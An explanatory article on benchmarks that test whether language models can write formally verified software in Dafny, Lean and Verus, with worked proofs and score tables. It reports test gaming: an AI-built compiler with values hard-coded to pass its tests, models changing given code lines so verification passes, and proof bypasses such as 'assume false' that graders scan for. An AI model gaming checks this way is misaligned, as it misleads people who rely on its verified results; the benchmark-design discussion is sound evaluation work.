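# Benchmarks for whether language models can write formally verified software

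## Specifications, proofs and the tools that check them

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, with a proof that a machine checks. For most of the field's history people wrote these proofs by hand, which was slow and expensive, and very little software was verified. Since 2023 researchers have built benchmarks (standard problem sets with automatic grading) to test whether large language models can write the proofs instead. The best known, DafnyBench, gives a model a correct program with part of its proof missing. Other benchmarks require the model to write the program too, or the specification.

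A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right one. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeats the old observation that tests can show that bugs are present but typically cannot show that they are absent. One of its examples is Shellshock, a security hole that went unnoticed in the Unix shell Bash for 25 years. A proof covers every input that the specification allows. A routine that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to test, but a proof about it may be only a few lines long.

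Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean system described below, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that a system working towards a fixed set of tests can end up satisfying only those tests. His example is a C compiler, built by AI agents, with values hard-coded to pass its test suite. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) suggests that proofs might suit language models in particular, because a false proof step does no harm when the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Both arguments assume that the specification captures what people wanted, but a specification may be too weak, meaning that it admits wrong programs.

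### The largest element of an array

A small task will serve as the example from here on: return the largest element of an array of integers. Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier, the program that checks whether code meets its specification. A complete solution in Dafny looks like this:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall p :: 0 <= p < a.Length ==> a[p] <= m
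  ensures exists p :: 0 <= p < a.Length && a[p] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall p :: 0 <= p < i ==> a[p] <= m
    invariant exists p :: 0 <= p < i && a[p] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code adapts Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file that ships with Dafny's source code, from a sequence to an array.

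The `requires` line is a precondition, which the method may assume about its inputs. Here the array must not be empty, since an empty array has no largest element. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold of the result. The upper-bound postcondition is that `a[p]` is at most `m` for every valid index `p`. The membership postcondition is that some element equals `m`.

Together the two postconditions leave only one possible answer. The original file includes a short lemma proving this. If two numbers both satisfy the postconditions, each occurs in the array, so neither can exceed the other and they are equal. A method could pass by returning one more than the largest element if the specification had only the upper-bound postcondition, or by always returning `a[0]` if it had only the membership postcondition.

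Dafny checks methods one at a time. When another method calls `Largest`, Dafny requires a proof that the array is not empty, then assumes that the two postconditions hold after the call. It ignores the body of `Largest`, so the caller can rely only on what the specification states.

### What the verifier has to establish

The body starts with the first element as its candidate, checks the rest, and replaces the candidate whenever it finds a larger one. A person can see at once that this works, but the loop is hard for a verifier because the array may have any length, so the proof has to cover any number of passes.

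The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. The example has a range invariant (`i` lies between 1 and the length of the array), an upper-bound invariant (no element before position `i` exceeds `m`) and a membership invariant (`m` occurs somewhere before position `i`). The last two are the postconditions restricted to the part of the array the loop has already visited.

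Dafny first checks that the invariants hold when the loop begins, where `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`. The range invariant becomes `1 <= 1 <= a.Length`, which follows from the precondition. The only index below 1 is 0, so the upper-bound invariant reduces to `a[0] <= a[0]` and the membership invariant to `a[0] == a[0]`.

Next comes a single pass, at an arbitrary point in the run. Dafny assumes the three invariants and the loop's condition, `i < a.Length`, and must show that the invariants hold again at the end of the pass. There are two cases:

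- If `a[i] > m`, then `m` becomes `a[i]`. Every earlier element was at most the old `m`, so it is smaller than the new one. The new `m` occurs at position `i`.
- If `a[i] <= m`, then `m` stays as it was. The element at `i` does not exceed it, and `m` still occurs wherever it occurred before.

Then `i` goes up by one. It cannot exceed `a.Length`, because it was below `a.Length` when the pass began. All three invariants are therefore true for the new value of `i`. This is mathematical induction, with the entry check as the base case and the pass as the inductive step, so the proof covers arrays of every length.

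The loop stops only when `i >= a.Length`, and the range invariant ensures that `i <= a.Length`, so `i` equals `a.Length` when the loop ends. Replacing `i` with `a.Length` in the upper-bound and membership invariants gives exactly the two postconditions.

Dafny also proves some properties that the specification doesn't state. One is that every array access is within bounds. The precondition guarantees this for `a[0]`, and the range invariant and the loop's condition guarantee it for `a[i]`. Dafny also proves that the loop terminates, because `a.Length - i` decreases with each pass and cannot drop below zero. Dafny finds this measure by itself here, but in harder programs the programmer has to supply it. The official Dafny guide explains that without a termination check, a loop with an empty body would pass, because it changes nothing and so keeps its invariants true.

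Verification can catch plausible mistakes that tests miss. Suppose the programmer starts `m` at 0 instead of `a[0]` and runs the loop from position 0. The method then gives the right answer for any array that contains a zero or a positive number, and a careless set of tests would include only such arrays. For an array holding only −5 and −2, it returns 0. Dafny rejects this version without running it, because the array might not contain 0 and so Dafny cannot prove that the membership invariant holds before the first pass.

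### Correct code that does not verify

Deleting one line, the upper-bound invariant, from the correct program doesn't change how the method runs, and it still returns the largest element. The two remaining invariants still hold on entry and after every pass. But at the end of the loop, Dafny can use only the facts that `i` equals the length of the array and that `m` occurs in it. Both would also be true if `m` were the smallest element, so Dafny reports that it could not prove the upper-bound postcondition, and the program fails to verify.

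Deleting the membership invariant causes the same problem for the membership postcondition. Deleting the range invariant causes a different error, because the other invariants refer to `a[p]` for every `p` below `i`, and without bounds on `i` those references may run past the end of the array. The Dafny guide shows both errors in this order, using a method that searches an array for a key. Verification fails on a postcondition until an invariant records which elements the loop has already examined. It then fails on an index out of range, and succeeds once `i` is bounded.

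Finding a good invariant takes some judgement, because each pass has to preserve it and it has to be strong enough to establish the postcondition when the loop ends. An easy mistake is to write `i < a.Length` in the range invariant, which fails because `i` equals the length after the last pass.

Hints are loop invariants or assertions (claims that something holds at a certain line) that a person or a model adds so that the proof succeeds. They do not change what the program does. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) deletes the hints and tests whether models can put them back.

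A failed verification can also mean either that the code and the specification disagree, or that they agree but Dafny lacks the facts to prove it. According to the guide, it can be hard to tell which. The same difficulty arises when a model tries to repair its own failed attempt.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Nobody wrote out the case analysis above for Dafny. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. The programmer annotates the code, and a tool translates the code and annotations into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. The tool passes these to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic logic engine that tries to prove each formula, and reports which ones failed. Dafny uses a solver called Z3. Before such solvers became powerful, people proved full correctness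 with pen and paper or in interactive proof assistants, as Leino recalls in *Dafny*, the 2010 paper that presented the language.

Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language used for operating systems and other low-level code. It also has `requires` and `ensures` clauses and relies on Z3. According to the Verus guide, the solver can usually prove simple facts about integers and true-or-false values without help, but for proofs by induction the programmer usually has to write out the induction as a recursive function. Rust's type system reduces the solver's work, because its rules on which part of a program may use which piece of memory settle many questions that would otherwise go to the solver.

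Verus requires a proof that Rust's integer arithmetic cannot overflow, which the Dafny example did not need. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer of any size, but Rust's integers have a fixed width. A `u8`, for example, holds values from 0 to 255, and a larger sum overflows. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* gives a minimal example, a function that adds two 64-bit numbers, with a postcondition that the result is their sum. The function fails to verify until it has a precondition that both inputs are below 1,000,000. Alternatively, the function can check for overflow at run time and return a special value when it occurs, which changes the postcondition as well as the code.

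Specifications in Verus can still use unbounded integers. As Verus' *Integer types* explains, addition there never overflows, so a programmer can write `x + y < 256` as a precondition for adding two `u8` values. A Rust version of `Largest` would verify with little extra work, because it compares elements and does arithmetic only on the counter, which is bounded by the array's length. A method that added up the elements would need a bound on their total.

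Lean works differently. It is a proof assistant, a system in which the author writes the proof out and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Rocq and Isabelle belong to the same family. Lean is also a programming language, and the example might look like this, with a list in place of the array:

```lean
def largest : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | [x] => x
  | x :: y :: rest => max x (largest (y :: rest))

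theorem largest_spec (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    largest l ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ largest l := by
  sorry
```

The definition contains the code, and the theorem states the specification. The assumption `h`, that the list is not empty, serves as the precondition, and the membership and upper-bound conditions come after the colon. The definition returns 0 for an empty list only because a Lean function normally needs a value for every input. The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof, and benchmark builders leave it there for the model to replace. A proof would use induction on the list. For a single element, the claim is immediate. For a longer list, the proof assumes the claim for everything after the first element and then treats the two outcomes of `max` separately, much as in the two cases of the loop.

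Users write such proofs with tactics, which are commands that carry out steps such as starting an induction or simplifying a formula. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic produces a piece of proof in Lean's core language, and the kernel does nothing except check these pieces. A faulty tactic therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted. Some tactics search for proofs automatically, so Lean users do not spell out every detail either.

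The two designs therefore differ in their trusted base, which is everything a person must assume is correct in order to accept a proof. For Dafny and Verus, it includes the translation into formulas and the solver, both large programs, and the Verus developers say they do not plan to verify their verifier or the Rust compiler. Lean proofs are checked by its kernel, which de Moura puts at a few thousand lines. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs warns that the kernel can check whether a theorem has a valid proof, but not what the theorem means. A theorem that looks finished may also depend on a lemma whose own proof is still `sorry`, and a separate command lists such dependencies. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them.

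De Moura also thinks the kernel design suits AI better because Lean shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available after each tactic. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes push-button solvers as returning only pass or fail. He is hardly neutral, and he overstates this point, since Dafny reports which invariant or postcondition it failed to prove. His other complaint, that proofs relying on a solver's heuristics often break when the solver changes version, is harder to dismiss. The advantage of solvers is that they require less writing. Dafny's solver could prove `Largest` with only three lines of hints.

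### What a model may have to write

The three parts of the example are the specification, the code and the proof. In Dafny and Verus, the proof consists mostly of hints scattered through the code, while in Lean it is a separate text. A benchmark can supply any of these parts and require the model to write the others. In their full, end-to-end problems, Deng and colleagues give only a plain-language description and ask for all three parts. Their easier variants ask for only the specification, only the proof, or the code together with its proof. Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for writing code and proof from a formal specification.

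| Section | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| How DafnyBench tests models on missing proof hints | Specification and code | Proof (the hints) |
| Writing code and proof from a given specification | Specification | Code and proof |
| Writing the specification from a plain-language description | Description, sometimes with code | Specification; in end-to-end tasks, code and proof as well |
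| All later sections | Any of these | Any of these |

### Why verified software stayed rare

The effort that a large proof takes is best documented for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small innermost part of an operating system. Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that designing and programming seL4 took 2.2 person-years. Proving that the C code met its specification took about 20 person-years, of which some 9 went into general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. Kleppmann notes that the team produced 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of C.

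Klein and colleagues did not consider this expensive. They put the whole project at $362 per line of code, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-grade security certification with weaker requirements. They also expected a second kernel built by the same method to take only 8 person-years in total, about twice the estimate for ordinary engineering with no assurance. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed another 144.

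Few programs need as much assurance as a certified kernel, and the work of verification continues after the first proof. One person needed two or three days to verify small optimisations to seL4 that had taken a day to program. Loughridge and colleagues say that verifying code can easily take more than ten times the human work of writing it, which is close to seL4's ratio of nine to one, and that the tools take a long time to learn. Kleppmann makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's.

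Kleppmann argues that formal verification is rare because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. Users also bear much of the cost of a bug, while the developer would have to pay for the proof. If language models could write the proofs, most of the human labour would no longer be needed. Someone would still have to get the specification right, which takes expertise, but Kleppmann expects this to be far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

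## How DafnyBench tests models on missing proof hints

DafnyBench gives a model a finished program and its specification, and the model writes only the hints. Loughridge and colleagues released it in June 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It has 782 programs totaling about 53,000 lines of code. The largest earlier collections of this kind, Clover and dafny-synthesis, had 66 and 153 programs by the team's count, while benchmarks for proving mathematical theorems had more than 100,000 theorems.

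### Where the programs come from

Most of the programs come from GitHub, where the team downloaded every public Dafny file posted before the end of 2023, about 15,000. Many were near-copies, so the team used a script to compare them and kept one file from each group of similar ones, which left about 5,000. The script estimates how similar two files are by dividing the number of distinct short runs of symbols they share by the number that occur in either.

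The team then ran Dafny on these files and dropped those that failed to verify. It also dropped the Clover files, which it added back separately. That left 1,112 files. Of these, 374 had no postconditions, and 459 had no assertions or invariants to delete. The two groups overlap, and removing both left 556 programs.

A lot of DafnyBench appears to be university coursework, judging by repository names such as *Dafny-Exercises*, *cs245-verification* and *CS494-final-project*, with some research code such as *ironsync-osdi2023* mixed in. Students often solve the same exercises, and the deduplication script may have missed some repeats. Bursuc and colleagues later built 443 vericoding tasks from DafnyBench, and their check flagged 42% as near-duplicates. They had split the larger files into single methods, which may explain some of the duplication, but DafnyBench probably contains fewer than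 782 distinct problems.

The other 226 programs come from the two earlier collections. Clover supplied 62 textbook programs, which its creators had used to test a method for checking that code, specification and description agree. The remaining 164 come from dafny-synthesis, which Misu and colleagues adapted from a set of basic Python exercises. Dafny-synthesis originally tests whether a model can write a verified Dafny method from a plain-language description. According to *ATLAS* (2025), it has 178 test tasks, and GPT-4 had the best score when the benchmark was released, at 53.4%. *ATLAS* reports 65.8% for a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that was trained on synthetic Dafny programs and given five tries per task. Loughridge and colleagues note that GPT-4 translated the dafny-synthesis problems into Dafny, so problems too hard for GPT-4 to verify may be missing.

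The average DafnyBench program has about two methods, one function and 1.4 lemmas. It is 1,916 characters long, including 261 characters of hints. It is between four and five times as long as `Largest` and has twice as much hint text. The longest program has 28,736 characters.

### The task on the largest-element example

To make a problem, Loughridge and colleagues delete every assertion and loop invariant from a program that verifies. `Largest` would then look like this:

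```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall p :: 0 <= p < a.Length ==> a[p] <= m
  ensures exists p :: 0 <= p < a.Length && a[p] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

This version does not verify, and the model has to return the whole program with enough hints for Dafny to accept it. Loughridge and colleagues did not mark where the hints had been, because markers would make the task easier and less like real use. In `Largest` the only sensible place for hints is the head of the loop, but an assertion can go between almost any two statements, so a longer program has many possible places.

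An answer counts as a success if it meets three conditions:

1. Dafny verifies the returned program.
2. Every precondition and postcondition is still there, unchanged.
3. The model has not used `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, which make Dafny accept a program without a real proof.

A model's hints do not have to match the deleted ones. For `Largest`, a model could write `0 <= i <= a.Length` where the original has `1 <= i <= a.Length`, and the proof would still succeed. The second condition stops a model from deleting the upper-bound postcondition to avoid having to supply the upper-bound invariant.

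Loughridge and colleagues illustrate the grading with a binary search of a sorted array. The program verifies with two lines of invariants, but without them Dafny reports an index out of range and a postcondition it could not prove. A model also receives such messages after a failed attempt.

### The scores in 2024

Each model had up to ten attempts at each program, stopping at the first success. After a failure, it received Dafny's error message and tried again. The prompt asked for the "strongest possible annotations" and told the model never to modify the given lines. Its wording differed slightly between models because Claude 3 Opus tended to add explanations that kept the file from compiling.

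| Model | Programs solved within ten attempts | Share solved of the programs that need hints (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7b-Instruct | 28.0% | 2% |
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |

The bottom row is the no-hint baseline. Dafny verifies 26.9% of the programs after the hints are removed, so a model could score that much by returning every file unchanged. One of the Clover programs, for example, has no loop and returns `x*3`, with the postcondition that the result equals `3*x`. The solver can prove this without hints. Such programs make up 72 of the 164 from dafny-synthesis, 23 of the 62 from Clover and 113 of the 556 from GitHub. (These add up to 208, or 26.6%, slightly less than the published baseline.) Every GitHub program originally had at least one assertion or invariant,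 so those 113 contained hints that weren't necessary for verification.

The right-hand column corrects for this baseline. Claude 3 Opus solved 67.8% of all programs. Subtracting the 26.9% that need no hints leaves 40.9%, which is about 56% of the 73.1% that do need them. This is a minimum, because the subtraction assumes that the model solved every program that needs no hints. A model can fail on one of these by adding an invariant that Dafny cannot prove, since Dafny rejects such invariants even when they are unnecessary. For the same total score, each such failure means that the model solved one more program that does need hints.

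The correction matters most for CodeLlama, the weakest model. Its 28% score came almost entirely from programs that Dafny could already verify alone. Loughridge and colleagues observed that the model sometimes copied these programs with small changes, and that it failed to add hints where they were needed.

The best models solved about 54% of the programs on their first attempt, and their success rate levelled off at around 65% by about the fifth. Loughridge and colleagues concluded that either the models used Dafny's error messages poorly or the underlying task was too hard for them.

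Success also fell as programs got longer and as more hint text was deleted. These two effects are hard to separate because longer programs tend to need more hints. The amount of hint text is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, checked each deleted annotation against the stripped program and found that Dafny could already prove about two thirds of them. Most of the necessary hints are loop invariants. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) counts 472 programs that fail to verify when only their invariants are missing. About 570 fail when the assertions are missing too, so around 100 programs seem to depend on assertions alone, though the two counts come from different set-ups.

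### The 2025 re-run

Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models, keeping the original programs, prompts and ten attempts. Their main change was to double the maximum answer length to about 8,200 tokens (word fragments), because newer models write out long reasoning before answering. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the re-run as a way to measure models' progress on an unchanged benchmark.

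| Model | Programs tried | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 782 | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 782 | 85.2% |
| Grok Code | 782 | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 278 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 437 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 621 | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 768 | 72.0% |
| Model union | 782 | 96.8% |

Four of the models ran on fewer than 782 programs. Bursuc and colleagues treat these subsets as random samples, so the four scores are less precise, GLM-4.5's by a few points. GPT-5's low score probably reflects the answer limit more than its ability. An attempt that hit the limit restarted up to three times and then counted as a failure, and Bursuc and colleagues attribute GPT-5's score to this.

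Their abstract describes the progress as a rise from 68% to 96%, but the first figure is one model's score in 2024, while the second is the share of programs that at least one of seven models solved in 2025, with up to ten attempts each. The best single model's score rose from 67.8% to 89.2%. Among the programs that need hints, it rose from at least 56% to at least 85%, assuming that the no-hint baseline is the same in the newer version of Dafny used for the re-run. The share of these programs that the best model failed to solve fell by about two thirds in a little over a year, which is still a large improvement.

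### Errors in the files and the grading

Both sets of scores come from files and checks with some faults. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) found that 70 of the 782 stripped programs did not compile because the method used to delete the hints had damaged the surrounding code. Repairing the files raised the scores of the two Claude models they tested by about four percentage points.

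The other fault inflates scores. The three conditions for success protect the specification but do not cover the code. The prompt forbids changes to the given lines, but a model returns the whole file and may change them anyway. Banerjee and colleagues show a model replacing `b := a+1` with `b := a` at the start of a loop. If Dafny accepts such an answer, it has verified a different program from the one in the problem. Banerjee and colleagues report that the original checks do not reliably catch such changes, which partly inflated earlier results. Their own check uses Dafny's parser to remove the model's hints, then requires the rest to match the given program exactly.

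It is hard to say how much the two faults affected the 2025 scores. All but 25 programs verified for at least one model. If the re-run included all 70 damaged files, at least 45 of them still verified for some model, presumably because the model repaired the damage while adding hints.

### Scores in 2026

Banerjee and colleagues also showed how much a model's score depends on the system around it. In their system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 86.2% with ten attempts, about 16 points more than it scored with error messages alone. The system removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove and tries again with the rest, which added about three points. A list of eight general-purpose hints added another ten.

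One of these hints is the assertion `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`. The expression `a[..i]` stands for the first `i` elements of an array, and `a[..]` for all of them. A loop invariant usually describes `a[..i]`, so it covers `a[..a.Length]` when the loop ends, but the postcondition may refer to `a[..]`. The two are obviously equal to a person, but the solver may not use that fact until an assertion states it. Much of what the 2024 models lacked was therefore knowledge of Dafny's quirks, which a short list could supply.

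Breen, Letson and colleagues reported in *AxDafny* (June 2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%). Their system allows up to 20 attempts and keeps notes on what has failed. GPT-5.5 solved 88.9% in the same system. It solved 92.0% when it could also add its own lemmas, which the standard task does not allow, so some of its failures were due to that restriction.

Pass@1, the share of programs that a model solves with its first answer, was 68.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54.6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score is about the same as the best first attempts in 2024. Further attempts added roughly 10 to 15 points for the best models in 2024, and 25 to 33 points in 2026. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the progress since 2024 comes from what models do after a failure.

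The highest score so far for a single model is 95.4%, which Ma and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.7 in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90.7%. Both worked as agents, with up to 20 turns to run Dafny, test the program on an input and revise their answer. The specification check was stricter than the original and did not allow the model to weaken, strengthen, drop or add any clause. These scores cover only part of DafnyBench, because Ma and colleagues used the rest to train a smaller open model, which rose from 67.4% to 76.7%. Even before this training, the smaller model was about level with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The best models now score above 90%, which leaves little room for DafnyBench to distinguish between them.

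### What the task leaves out

The programs and their original hints were public on GitHub before many of these models were trained, so a model may have memorized some answers. Loughridge and colleagues list the repositories they used and ask developers to keep them out of the training data of any model tested on DafnyBench. The risk has probably grown since 2024, because the benchmark is now on GitHub too, with solutions.

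Each program also fits in a single file. Loughridge and colleagues chose this to avoid external libraries and code spread over several files, both of which are normal in larger projects. Tan, who ran the 2025 test, sees the results as evidence of rapid progress on "localized" proof repair, but notes that DafnyBench does not test whether a model can build proofs inside an existing project or fix a faulty specification.

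DafnyBench's biggest omission is that models don't have to write the specification or the code. A person wrote or checked the specification, and the code is known to satisfy it because the original file verified. When verification fails, a model therefore only has to fix its hints, whereas a programmer usually has to consider that the code or specification might be wrong. Ma and colleagues removed part of this help by also deleting the bodies of the methods and lemmas, which turned DafnyBench into 750 vericoding tasks.

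## Writing code and proof from a given specification

In a vericoding task, the model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof. For `Largest`, it would receive the header, the `requires` and `ensures` lines, and an empty body, and would have to write both the loop and the invariants. Bursuc and colleagues coined the word "vericoding" as a counterpart to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a plain-language request without a proof.

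A model that must also write the code may get it wrong. But unlike in DafnyBench, it can choose any implementation that meets the specification, including one that is easy to prove correct. For instance, the recursive `largest` in Lean takes the list apart the same way induction does, so the proof can follow the structure of the code. A loop that updates a variable would return the same numbers but be more awkward to prove correct. In *Proving the Coding Interview*, Dougherty and Mehta (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote such loop-style Lean code, which lacks the inductive structure that proofs rely on.

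Bursuc and colleagues let models change their code between attempts, so a model stuck on a proof can simplify the program. Two other Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and Verina, require the model to settle on its code before it starts the proof.

### Adding two numbers stored as bits

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks and went into the experiments. They come from collections of coding problems, the documentation of the Python library NumPy, and earlier verification benchmarks including DafnyBench, and models translated many of them from one language into another. Bursuc and colleagues wrote one group of tasks, BigNum, themselves. It covers arithmetic on numbers too large for a machine integer, which cryptography needs. One BigNum task is to add two numbers stored as lists of bits. With shorter names than in the original,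 the Lean version is:

```lean
def isBits (s : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, i < s.length → (s[i]? = some 0 ∨ s[i]? = some 1)

def value : List Int → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | b :: rest => b.toNat + 2 * value rest

def add (s t : List Int) : List Int :=
  sorry

theorem add_correct (s t : List Int) (hs : isBits s) (ht : isBits t) :
    isBits (add s t) ∧ value (add s t) = value s + value t := by
  sorry
```

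`isBits` is true of a list if every element is 0 or 1. `value` gives the number a list represents, lowest bit first, so `[0, 1, 1]` represents 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. To satisfy the theorem, `add` must turn two lists of bits into a list of bits whose value is the sum of theirs. The model fills in both `sorry` holes and may add helper functions and lemmas.

One solution adds the bits position by position and carries, as taught at school. The proof uses induction to show a slightly more general claim, that with an incoming carry `c`, the result has the value `value s + value t + c`. Suppose the two lists start with bits `a` and `b` and continue with `s'` and `t'`. The method writes a bit `d` and passes on a carry `c'`, chosen so that `a + b + c = d + 2c'`. By the induction hypothesis, the rest of the result has the value `value s' + value t' + c'`, so the whole result has the value `d + 2(value s' +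 value t' + c')`. Replacing `d + 2c'` with `a + b + c` turns this into `(a + 2 value s') + (b + 2 value t') + c`, which is `value s + value t + c`. The theorem is the case where `c` is 0.

A shortcut is to convert both lists to ordinary numbers with `value`, add them, and convert the sum back to bits. The proof then needs only a lemma that the conversion back is correct, and nothing about carries. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) includes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 that uses this shortcut on a related BigNum task.

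The Verus version, again with shorter names, looks much the same:

```rust
spec fn is_bits(s: Seq<i8>) -> bool {
    forall|i: int| 0 <= i < s.len() ==> (s[i] == 0 || s[i] == 1)
}

spec fn value(s: Seq<i8>) -> int
    decreases s.len()
{
    if s.len() == 0 { 0 }
    else { s[0] + 2 * value(s.subrange(1, s.len() as int)) }
}

fn add(s: &Vec<i8>, t: &Vec<i8>) -> (r: Vec<i8>)
    requires is_bits(s@) && is_bits(t@)
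    ensures is_bits(r@), value(r@) == value(s@) + value(t@)
{
    assume(false); unreached()
}
```

A `Vec<i8>` is a Rust list of 8-bit integers, and `s@` is the same list treated as a mathematical sequence. The body is a placeholder, like `sorry` in Lean, that lets Verus accept the unfinished file.

`add` cannot call `value`, because a `spec fn` exists only for the proof and disappears when the program compiles. Bursuc and colleagues used such functions partly to stop models from copying the specification into the code. Rust also has no built-in integer type wide enough for bit lists of arbitrary length. The model therefore has to add bit by bit and prove that nothing overflows. Two bits and a carry add up to at most 3, which fits in an `i8`, but Verus can prove this only when given that every element is 0 or 1.

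A task that looks the same in Lean and Verus can be harder in one of them. GPT-5 solved eight of the 62 BigNum tasks in Lean and two in Verus, although it did better in Verus on the benchmark overall. The lazy solution may be part of the reason.

### The procedure

Bursuc and colleagues used the same loop for every model and language:

```text
prompt := task file with its holes marked
repeat at most 5 times (10 times for BigNum):
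    blocks := the model's replacement for each hole
    file   := original task file with the blocks inserted
    scan the blocks for bypasses
    run Dafny, Verus or Lean on the file
    if the scan and the verifier both pass: stop, solved
    prompt := original file + failed file + error messages
stop, not solved
```

The model returns only the contents of the holes, and a script inserts them into the original file. This prevents the model from weakening the specification. DafnyBench has to check for weakened specifications afterwards because its models return the whole program. The scan looks for constructs that make a verifier accept an incomplete proof, such as `sorry` or a new axiom in Lean and `assume` in Dafny and Verus. Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one hole and close it in a later one, which would comment out the specification between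 them, but no model did this.

### Scores in 2025

The scores most often quoted from the benchmark are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. These are model unions over nine models with at least five attempts each, which gave every task 45 or more chances. Tan sets the unions beside the best single models:

| Language | Best single model | Its score | Model union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
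| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

In Dafny, the three best models, including the small GPT-5 mini, scored within two points of each other. In Lean, GPT-5 was well ahead of the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 11.9%. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36.2% of the Dafny tasks but almost none in Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues also compared three predictors of success. Specification length was the weakest. Some short specifications are very hard to meet (their example is Fermat's Last Theorem), and long ones often consist largely of helper definitions that the model does not have to write. Solution length was the strongest predictor, with success falling as solutions got longer, and the ratio of code length to specification length ranked between the two. However, solution length is known only after the model has answered. A model that is struggling may also write more,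 so long solutions could be a result of difficulty as well as a cause. The more informative finding is that models produced code easily and had most of their trouble with the proofs.

Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a plain-language description to the prompt gave no statistically significant improvement on the tasks taken from Verina, 157 of which were in Dafny. In Dafny, six of the nine models did slightly worse with the description, and the share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6%. This is not very surprising, since the verifier checks code only against the formal specification, which the models already had.

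The lowest union for any large group of tasks was 7.6%, on 603 Lean tasks made from NumPy's documentation. The union on the same group was 77.9% in Dafny and 55.8% in Verus. The Lean tasks state the specification as a Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and means that if the precondition holds before the program runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. `Largest`, with its `requires` and `ensures` lines, is in effect a Hoare triple. The Lean tasks use `mvcgen`, a new feature that breaks a triple into proof obligations, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly because the feature was so new. Without these tasks, the overall Lean union would have been about 33%.

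### Weaker specifications in FVAPPS

The Lean score leaves out 4,006 further tasks from FVAPPS (Formally Verified Automated Programming Progress Standards). Dougherty and Mehta built this benchmark from APPS, a collection of coding-interview problems with Python solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests of general properties in Python and then restated those properties as Lean theorems without proofs. This produced 4,715 tasks, with a median of four theorems each. For 2,089 of the tasks, Sonnet also wrote a Lean function that passed some basic tests. For 1,083 of those, automatic random testing found no counterexample to the theorems.

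A property can be true of the right answer without pinning it down. One FVAPPS problem concerns a crooked election. Each voter has a price, and also a threshold: once that many others support the candidate, the voter joins them for free. The task is to find the smallest sum that wins every vote. The specification consists of four theorems:

- The cost is at least 0.
- The cost is at most the sum of all the prices.
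- If every voter's threshold is 0, the cost is 0.
- For a single voter with threshold 0 and price 5, the cost is 0.

A function that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems. The first is true of any function here, because the result is a natural number. None of them requires that the money be enough to win the election.

Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours on this problem. Both the person and Sonnet would have finished quickly with a function that always returns 0, but each wrote a genuine algorithm. The person spent much of the effort proving that the algorithm terminates and did not finish a single theorem. Sonnet proved only trivial facts about its algorithm, even after 100 attempts at the second theorem.

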